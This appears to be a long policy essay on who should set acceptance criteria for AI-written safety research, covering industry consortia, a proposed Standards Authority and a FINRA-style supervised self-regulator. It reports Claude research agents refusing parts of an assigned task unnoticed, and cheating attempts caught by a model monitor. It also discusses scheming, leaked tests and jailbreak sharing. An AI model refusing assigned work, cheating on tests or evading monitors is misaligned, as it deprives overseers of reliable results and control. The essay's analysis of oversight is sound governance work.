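# Industry consortia and self-regulatory organizations as setters of acceptance criteria for AI-generated safety work

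## What it means to accept safety work done by AI, and who could set the standard

AI companies now use their own AI systems for part of the research into keeping those systems safe. The systems write tests for dishonest behaviour, build tools that monitor other AI systems, run experiments on training methods and draft arguments about risk. AI-generated safety work is any research, test, monitoring tool, proof or argument about an AI system's safety that AI largely produced. The frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have to decide when such work is good enough to rely on. An acceptance criterion is a stated condition that the work must meet before anyone relies on it, for example to release a model. Each lab could write its own criteria, the labs could agree on them through an industry body, or someone outside the industry could impose them.

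A team inside the lab is the first to decide whether to accept an AI's safety work. Suppose the lab's model has devised a new training method and produced results suggesting that the method makes models lie less. The team can use the method on the next model, ask for more tests, or drop it. It can also cite the results as evidence that the next model is safe to release, in which case people outside the lab depend on the results being right.

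### What a checker can verify

How much anyone can check beforehand depends on the kind of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success and answers that experts reliably agree on, while reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output of a fuzzy task is good.

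A machine-checkable proof about software is among the most clear-cut kinds of safety work. Suppose a lab's model writes a filter for the network its AI agents use, plus a formal proof that the filter never lets out a file marked secret. A proof checker, a program that tests every step against fixed rules of logic, will accept or reject the proof regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive they are. People still have to read the theorem, check that all the secret files are marked and that the code running on the network matches the code in the proof, and identify what the proof assumes. This usually takes far less reading than the proof itself, but a reviewer who skips it may accept a valid proof that doesn't show the network is protected.

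In August 2026 Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, reported an attempt to have Claude find training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and violations of privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it, checked the scores on public benchmarks and repeated the process. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper behind the announcement, reports that each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It measures success by the share of the "safety gap" closed, meaning how far a method moved the model towards a perfect score. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average. Six experienced human researchers averaged 20%, but they could not revise their proposals after seeing results,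 and Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison.

Anthropic asked whether the methods worked on tests that Claude had never seen, left the model's other abilities intact, and carried over to larger models. These are effectively acceptance criteria, and the best methods met them, on models up to 4.7 times larger. A checker with enough computing power can verify each one by rerunning the training, scoring the result on fresh tests and reading the transcripts for signs of cheating. Anthropic withheld the tests from Claude but chose them itself. A strictly held-out test is one that the developer never sees, so neither its staff nor its training runs can tune a method to it.

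Rerunning the benchmarks cannot show that they represent the behaviour people care about. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. An earlier trial shows how much a result can depend on the choice of test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes nine copies of Claude working on how a weak model can usefully train a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the possible gain in performance, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. Anthropic then tried the copies' best method on a production-scale model and found no statistically significant improvement. The company thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial, in which it scaled up only one idea. Still, the method would have passed an acceptance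 criterion based only on the first result.

A written argument that a model is safe to release is the hardest kind of safety work to check. Bowkis and colleagues call the end product of automated safety research an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They expect AI agents to assemble more and more of these assessments. For now, the best public examples are arguments that companies issue as their own, such as Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports, so using them to illustrate AI-written arguments involves some extrapolation.

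The case on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 report rests on numbered claims, which the blogger thezvi went through one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic grants that many of the other claims fail if this one is false. A checker can trace such dependencies, look up the evidence for each claim and catch slips. Reviewing the February edition, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. Judgement calls are harder to check. The August report treats its list of eight pathways to disaster as sufficient, and thezvi flatly disagrees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but found it plausible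 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR read the evidence differently from Anthropic even though it had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data.

### Two errors, and why AI authorship makes them harder to avoid

A checker can accept flawed work or reject sound work. Most people worry about the first error because it might lead a lab to release a dangerous model. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety research on very capable models lacks this protection, since a mistake may surface only after the lab has deployed the model. Rejecting sound work also does harm, because the lab either keeps using a worse method or redoes the research by hand while the rest of its development moves ahead quickly.

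How certain we should be before accepting a piece of work depends on the losses from accepting flawed work and rejecting sound work. Let *q* be the probability that the work is flawed, given the results of the checks. Let *L* be the loss from relying on flawed work and *D* the loss from rejecting sound work. The expected loss is *qL* if we rely on the work and (1 − *q*)*D* if we reject it, so acceptance makes sense only when *q* is below *D*/(*L* + *D*). If relying on flawed work causes 99 times as much loss as rejecting sound work, the work must be more than 99% likely to be sound.

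Who writes the criterion matters mainly because a lab bears *D* directly, as lost time and sales, while much of *L* would fall on people outside the lab. A lab that counts only its own losses will therefore set a lower standard than the public would want, even if everyone who works there is honest and competent.

AI authorship makes *q* harder to estimate, partly because AI does so much work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, a figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share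 had been under 1% in February. According to 吕 (2026), in the Yicai article *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, "led" means that people set a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from end to end, and people supervise, check and make the final decision. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic admits that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective.

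These figures cover all research and development, most of which is not safety work. The closest figure for safety, also in 吕's article, measures computing power. In a sample week in July, safety research took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. The share was about 12% for AI-driven research alone, so that research leaned more towards safety than the rest did. Neither number measures the fraction of safety research that AI performs. The labs' publications do support the claim that this fraction is substantial and growing, and that people still direct the work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

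The number of human reviewers does not grow at the same rate as AI-generated work. According to 吕, Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and about 50 of them go to human reviewers after automated filtering and a first review. Some problems get missed. A news story on the trading site Webull describes a case, disclosed by Anthropic in August, in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

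Suppose one piece of work in ten is flawed and reviewers catch 80% of the flawed pieces. Out of 1,000 pieces, 20 flawed ones get through. With ten times the output and equally careful reviewers, 200 get through. If the reviewers hurry and their catch rate drops to 40%, 600 do. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to hurry like this, and they also expect the errors to be harder to spot. Developers train models on human approval, so the mistakes that survive training tend to be the ones people overlook. An agent might also make mistakes that few human researchers would make and few reviewers would look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested.

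An AI that writes safety research may also share the flaws it is studying. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by the same AI agent, each giving some evidence that its successor is safe. To put illustrative odds on their example, suppose each paper has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the papers are wrong only when an assumption they all share is wrong, the chance is one in ten. Human scientists share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share training data and weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

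Labs already use their own models to check their models. In Anthropic's August experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 served as both the researcher and the monitor, which read about 1,600 transcripts and found cheating attempts in 39. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but it warns that later models may differ. Anthropic's August Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the report. Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code for this review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By thezvi's account, Claude raised at least one substantive objection to the report's argument, so the review had some value, but it cannot count as an independent check.

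### Four jobs and the bodies that could do them

The phrase "setting the standard" often covers four jobs: writing the criterion, testing work against it, deciding whether a given piece of work passes, and punishing those who break the rules. Different people can do each job, and arguments about self-regulation often get confused because one side is talking about who writes the rules and the other about who enforces them.

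OpenAI offers a clear example of one organization setting a goal, defining it and judging whether it has been met. In 2025 it set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and this September it announced that it had succeeded, based on its own definition and measurements. The self-assessment mattered little in this case, because the goal concerned ability and OpenAI was not asking anyone to rely on the result for safety. The same arrangement would look weaker if the question were whether an AI's safety research is fit to support a release.

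Anthropic has handed part of the testing to outsiders but keeps the other jobs and some control over the testing. For a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it obtained written reviews from an internal stress-testing team and from METR. Both endorsed its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster, so outside readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

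Five kinds of institution could take on the four jobs. An industry consortium is a voluntary body of companies that agrees on practices but has no legal power over its members. One example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the labs' non-profit safety consortium since 2023. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. It becomes a supervised SRO when membership is compulsory and a government agency (the supervisor) can approve, change or overturn its rules and decisions. The usual model is FINRA, the SRO for US broker-dealers. A government regulator does the work under its own legal authority. An independent standard-setter is separate from both the industry and the enforcement agencies, and mostly just writes standards.

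| Type of body | Writes the criterion | Tests the work | Decides the case | Punishes breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | The member labs, by agreement | Each lab, or a checker it picks | Each lab, for its own work | No one with legal power; members can at most expel one another |
| Unsupervised SRO | The SRO | The SRO, or checkers it approves | The SRO | The SRO, but a member can leave |
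| Supervised SRO | The SRO, with the supervisor's approval | The SRO, or checkers it approves | The SRO; the supervisor can overturn it | The SRO, with the supervisor behind it |
| Government regulator | The agency, within the law | The agency, or labs and auditors under its rules | The agency, subject to the courts | The agency and the courts |
| Independent standard-setter | Experts outside the labs | Whoever adopts the standard | Whoever adopts the standard | No one, unless a law or contract makes the standard binding |

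Real bodies don't fit neatly into single rows. Peer review, as US nuclear operators practise it through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is a method of testing that could be used in several rows. Google has proposed a supervised body to which developers would certify their own models, so much of the testing would stay with developers.

Almost none of the current proposals were drawn up with AI-generated safety work in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans that the heads of three labs had published by July 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a body like FINRA, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum like the one for atomic energy. All three plans concern outside scrutiny of models before public release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier,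 Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) added Microsoft and Meta to the comparison and found sharp disagreement over whether anyone should be able to block a release. Meta rejects review before release altogether and would instead give the government models while they are still being trained. Its proposal still concerns the examination of models, as does Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which covers procedures for determining whether a model could, for instance, help someone develop biological weapons.

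Extending any of these plans to AI-generated safety work is therefore an inference, and the fit is imperfect. A release has a date and a particular model that someone can test, while safety work accumulates inside the lab for months beforehand. A body that controls releases could influence that work indirectly, by refusing to count evidence that fails a criterion, such as results that nobody outside the lab has rerun. The other route is to put checkers inside the lab. Anthropic plans something like this, with evaluators from several outside organisations given access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It has said they would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. It has not offered them the further power to rule on whether a particular piece of Claude's research is good enough to rely on.

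## The case for the labs setting the standard together

A reviewer judging Claude's research has to know how Claude works, how Anthropic trained it and how it tends to cheat. Most people with this knowledge work at Anthropic, and the next best informed probably work at rival labs. The case for an industry consortium starts with the argument that, because the labs have the models, the unpublished methods and the staff, they should agree among themselves on the standards AI-generated safety work must meet before anyone relies on it.

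### Knowledge, speed and the cost of caution

Outsiders can get some of this knowledge by contract, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's research, but few are equipped to use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The shortage is probably worse for reviewing AI-generated research, because a reviewer who could not have done the research will struggle to see what is wrong with it.

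A consortium could also update its criteria quickly. Suppose a lab discovers that its research agents have been giving tests away through file names, as in the example from Bowkis and colleagues. It could tell the other labs that week, and they could add a check to their shared criterion by the end of the month. To change a binding rule, a US federal agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments and respond to them, which often takes more than a year.

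The Forum's record on speed is mixed. It published four technical reports in 15 weeks in 2025, but its members took 20 months from its founding to sign an information-sharing agreement. The reports mostly describe what members already do, and companies can agree on a description much faster than on a rule that forces one of them to change. Revising a standard in weeks seems realistic for technical fixes that require little change from any company.

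The economic argument is that a shared standard reduces what each lab loses by being cautious. Part of *D*, the loss from rejecting sound work in the formula given earlier, is business that goes to rivals who did not wait. Suppose a lab puts *L*, the loss from relying on flawed work, at 20 and *D* at 5, and 4 of those 5 are sales lost to rivals during the delay. It will accept work with up to a 20% chance of being flawed. If its rivals have to wait as well, *D* falls to 1, and the lab will accept only work with less than about a 5% chance. The lab would care no more about the public than before, so the standard would still be laxer than the public would want.

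The labs' own policies suggest that this effect is real. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares its members' safety frameworks, the documents in which a lab states which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. In the versions current in June 2025, three labs made their caution depend partly on what other developers did. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a competitor had released a similar system without comparable protection. Google warned that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same capability threshold without them. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to stay more protective than the competitor in question.

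Those clauses cover safeguards on models, and we can only infer that labs would reason the same way about checking AI-generated evidence. An agreement to wait also means that a cautious lab loses less business to its rivals, but it makes cheating more profitable, because a lab that stops waiting while the others hold back can win their customers. The case for an agreement therefore depends largely on whether the labs have kept earlier voluntary promises when doing so was expensive.

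### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, set out plans to identify best practices, advance safety research and share information with governments and others. The founders also wanted a public library of tests for frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and those six were still the only members when the Forum's executive director testified to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belongs, so members that made an agreement would still face some competitors not bound by it.

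To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model broadly, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives. Most of the six people on the board at the end of 2025 held policy posts, such as head of global affairs at Anthropic and head of national security policy at OpenAI. The founders had promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, and an older version of *Our mission* still mentioned one that would include academics and civil society, but the current page does not mention one.

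The Frontier Model Forum has a small budget. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million. That pays for meetings, reports and a secure channel, but not for rerunning the labs' experiments on any scale. The Forum also manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, financed by the four founders and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave about $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant helped the non-profit SecureBio build a 322-question test of whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test.

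The Forum organises its work into five streams: biology, cyber attacks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and safety frameworks. Its most consortium-like product is the information-sharing agreement that all members signed in March 2025. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page explains, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards);
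- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyber attacks and "model autonomy".

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used this exchange to develop test datasets for dangerous biological and cyber requests. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It gave no figures on how much each firm had contributed, so outsiders can't tell how actively members share.

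The channel also does less than a safety regulator would want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority within a set period after something goes wrong. Members can warn each other through the channel without telling anyone else.

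The Forum's technical reports come closest to acceptance criteria. *Third-Party Assessments* describes three ways for an outsider to confirm a lab's conclusions. In replication, the outsider reruns the lab's tests, usually concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. In a methodology review, the outsider checks whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. For example, a biology exam might detect the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. In a holistic review, the outsider follows the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. These methods would transfer well to AI-generated work. A reviewer could replicate a training method Claude devised, review the methodology of a test it wrote, and holistically review a safety argument it drafted. But the report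 describes current and emerging practice, and states that no prescribed standards exist.

None of the Frontier Model Forum's publications seems to address that transfer. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, and no title mentions AI-generated research or automated AI development. The closest is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from January 2026. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and labs read it for signs that their research agents are cheating.

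The reports discuss automated research as a danger. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* lists full automation of AI research and development among the threats from autonomous AI, because it could leave less time to deal with other risks. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests of whether a model can conduct AI research by itself, and *Third-Party Assessments* suggests rerunning those tests when a model scores just under the threshold. This guidance helps a lab find out whether its model can do research. But once the model is doing a good part of the lab's safety research, the lab also needs criteria for judging whether the results are right, and none of the three reports contains any.

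### The planned Standards Authority

Three of the Forum's members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, want a body with wider functions. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that they were already discussing one before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September 2026 for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

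The fullest account of that story is 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that in October the White House's AI task force gave Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, the job of setting up incident reporting. Two of the authority's four tasks may therefore overlap with the government's work.

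Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the founders modelled the authority on FINRA but that its enforcement powers remain undefined, so it is unclear what would happen to a lab that ignored it. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the industry. The three labs originally wanted federal oversight as well, but settled for a private body after that plan stalled. According to 李, the White House told them to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any further.

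Membership is also unsettled. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, though stronger models from them could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry fear that the three founders would be able to write entry requirements for their competitors. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical for another reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

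The founders hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The authority's present status is unclear. In late September the working group was still considering candidates for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as scientific adviser, METR founder Beth Barnes. It had not yet approached everyone on the list.

None of the functions reported so far directly concerns AI-generated safety work, but auditor certification looks like the easiest to extend to it. For instance, the authority could give candidates AI-written papers with planted errors and certify only those who find most of the errors.

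### The Joint Commitment

While the three labs were planning their authority, the White House obtained a broader but looser promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a two-page accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (other coverage has Musk signing for SpaceX). The Forum includes Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, but not Nvidia or Musk's company. No single voluntary arrangement yet includes all the leading US developers.

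The accord has four points, which its text describes as layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these groups and see that the company acts on them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

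The September text had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with its task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Point of the accord | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
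| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Companies face no penalty for missing any of these dates, and auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and doing nothing else. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed it as a route to self-regulation but conceded that it leaves other questions about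 governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

Still, the accord covers more of the labs' internal work than most plans for testing models before release, because its first point applies during training. If a lab's agents wrote the tool that monitors the next model while it trains, that tool would be one of the controls that the internal team and the external auditor must assess, so both would have to judge a piece of AI-generated safety work. This is an inference, since the four points do not mention such work. The minimum internal standards due in January would be an obvious place to specify what evidence an AI-written monitor needs before it counts as a control. As the deadlines stand, though, each company needs only its own internal standards, so the companies could satisfy the accord with six different sets.

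### Antitrust law

Antitrust law limits what the labs can agree to do together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge others by their effect on competition, and joint technical standards usually fall into this group. Sharing a jailbreak or agreeing how to report a test therefore carries fairly low legal risk. An agreement not to release a model until outsiders have replicated the supporting research looks riskier, because it directly delays products from reaching the market.

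Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves on the grounds that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. The labs would have a better argument if they presented a criterion as a measure of quality that helps customers rather than as a way to slow one another down. But much of the agreement's value comes from slowing one another down, which is what reduced *D* in the example above.

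Antitrust law also protects companies that a standard shuts out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading US labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of the fire code, and the Court held that they were not immune from an antitrust suit. An acceptance criterion that only a company with huge spare computing power could meet would invite the same challenge.

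Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and the Forum says its own channel has the legal mechanisms to comply. Such guidance would help labs share information but would not settle whether they may agree on limits. To address that question, they could describe a specific agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue, though the letter would not bind private plaintiffs.

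Congress could go further and pass an antitrust exemption. It has already reduced the antitrust exposure of joint research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government, by limiting damages and requiring courts to weigh the effects of a group's conduct. But a standards body qualifies only if it is open and balanced and offers appeals, and the protection does not extend to the companies taking part. A group of three labs that chose its own members would struggle to qualify. Encouragement from the White House does not make an agreement lawful either. The most secure remedy is probably a statute that gives a government agency power over the body's rules, which would make the consortium a supervised SRO.

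### What a consortium could do now

Labs could help AI-generated safety work considerably without agreeing to delay anything. The suggestions below are inferences from what the Forum and its members already do for model testing, and no consortium has announced any of them for work done by AI.

Of the standards the labs could set together, a common reporting format would take the least work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind documented their tests for chemical and biological risks in three model reports, and found that each included useful details that the others left out. On a form for AI-generated research, labs could report which model did the work, what people told it to do, which model monitored it, how many transcripts a person read, and how many attempts the agents abandoned. The number of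 abandoned attempts matters a lot, because a reader who sees only the best result can't tell that it was picked from many. If agents try 100 worthless training methods and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

The form could also require a named person to explain how the work supports the safety of the model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) similarly recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train, test and assure their systems, even as they automate those processes. It also warns that it is unclear what counts as meaningful human approval, so a signature alone would provide little assurance.

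Members could also replicate one another's results. In a day, ten graphics processors could repeat about 480 of the training runs in Anthropic's August experiment. Replication is much harder for results on a lab's largest models. *Third-Party Assessments* points out that it can require a nearly identical copy of the model and complete documentation, neither of which a lab wants to give a competitor. The second lab could instead try the method on its own model. A failure would be hard to interpret, but a success would be better evidence than a rerun, because it would show that the method works on a model the first lab never worked on.

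The second lab could also have its own AI look for mistakes. Models from different companies share much of their training data, so their errors would overlap, but probably less than those of two copies of Claude. In the earlier example of ten papers with a shared assumption, if the second lab's model caught a bad assumption half the time, the chance of all ten papers misleading the first lab would fall from one in ten to one in twenty.

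With pooled test sets, a lab would no longer choose all its own tests the way Anthropic did in that experiment. If six members each contributed the same number of hidden tests, five-sixths of the tests each member faced would come from competitors. The Forum's members already build private test datasets through their sharing agreement, but these tests would have to stay hidden from other members. A custodian would therefore have to keep and run the tests, and throw out any that a member had made unreasonably hard in order to embarrass a rival. The Forum would need more than $3 million a year to do that well.

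A consortium might also get help from a government without submitting to it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, the AI Security Institute offered to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, and said it did not want to impose requirements. One reason it gave was that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development, which is also when labs use most AI-generated safety work.

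Written safety arguments would be the hardest to standardise, but the Frontier Model Forum has started on a comparable problem. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreaks are to discover and use. Comments are open until 21 December 2026, and the Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It could run the same trial on AI-written safety arguments by sending one argument and a draft criterion to reviewers at several labs and comparing their verdicts. If the reviewers split evenly, the criterion would need more work before any lab used it to justify a release.

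## The case for a self-regulator under government supervision

The Frontier Model Forum could ask its members to replicate AI-generated research before relying on it, but it could do no more than expel a member that refused, and a company outside the Forum could ignore the request. A supervised SRO solves both problems, because companies must belong to it to do business and its rules are legally binding. In return, the companies help write those rules.

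### How FINRA works

FINRA regulates US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Legally it is a private non-profit corporation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Its power starts with compulsory membership, because every brokerage firm must join to trade and a firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts membership at more than 3,000 firms. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's.

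The SEC requires most of FINRA's governors to come from outside the industry. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on the present board. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and industry governors must have a current or recent association with one.

FINRA writes the rules, which cover matters such as ethical conduct, record-keeping and customer protection. When it proposes a substantial change to a rule, the public comments and the SEC decides whether to approve it, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them on its own initiative.

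FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. If FINRA fails to act against a broker, the SEC can bring its own case.

### The argument for copying it

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI version in April 2026. He argues mainly that competition puts careful labs at a disadvantage. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI had cut the time it spent testing models before release. If every lab has to meet the same standard, none loses customers by meeting it.

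A lab that breaks a voluntary agreement gains an advantage over the labs that keep it. Under Thomas's plan, that lab could face a fine or have its model suspended, so it would no longer benefit from breaking the rules.

Thomas also thinks a private body could hire people a government agency could not afford. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. In his July article he concedes that Congress could, in theory, let an ordinary regulator pay such salaries, collect fees from industry and skip the slower rule-making procedures. But he says Congress has never given a regulator all these freedoms, while it has repeatedly given them to SROs. The case for an SRO over the federal agency that Amodei prefers therefore rests mostly on a prediction about what Congress will pass.

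### From export controls to a stalled order

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Companies could decline, and *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

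The government soon found another way to block a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. OpenAI made significant changes to its next model, Sol, at the government's request. Both companies called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The labs had learned that officials could hold up a product worth billions of dollars without a settled procedure for deciding when to allow it.

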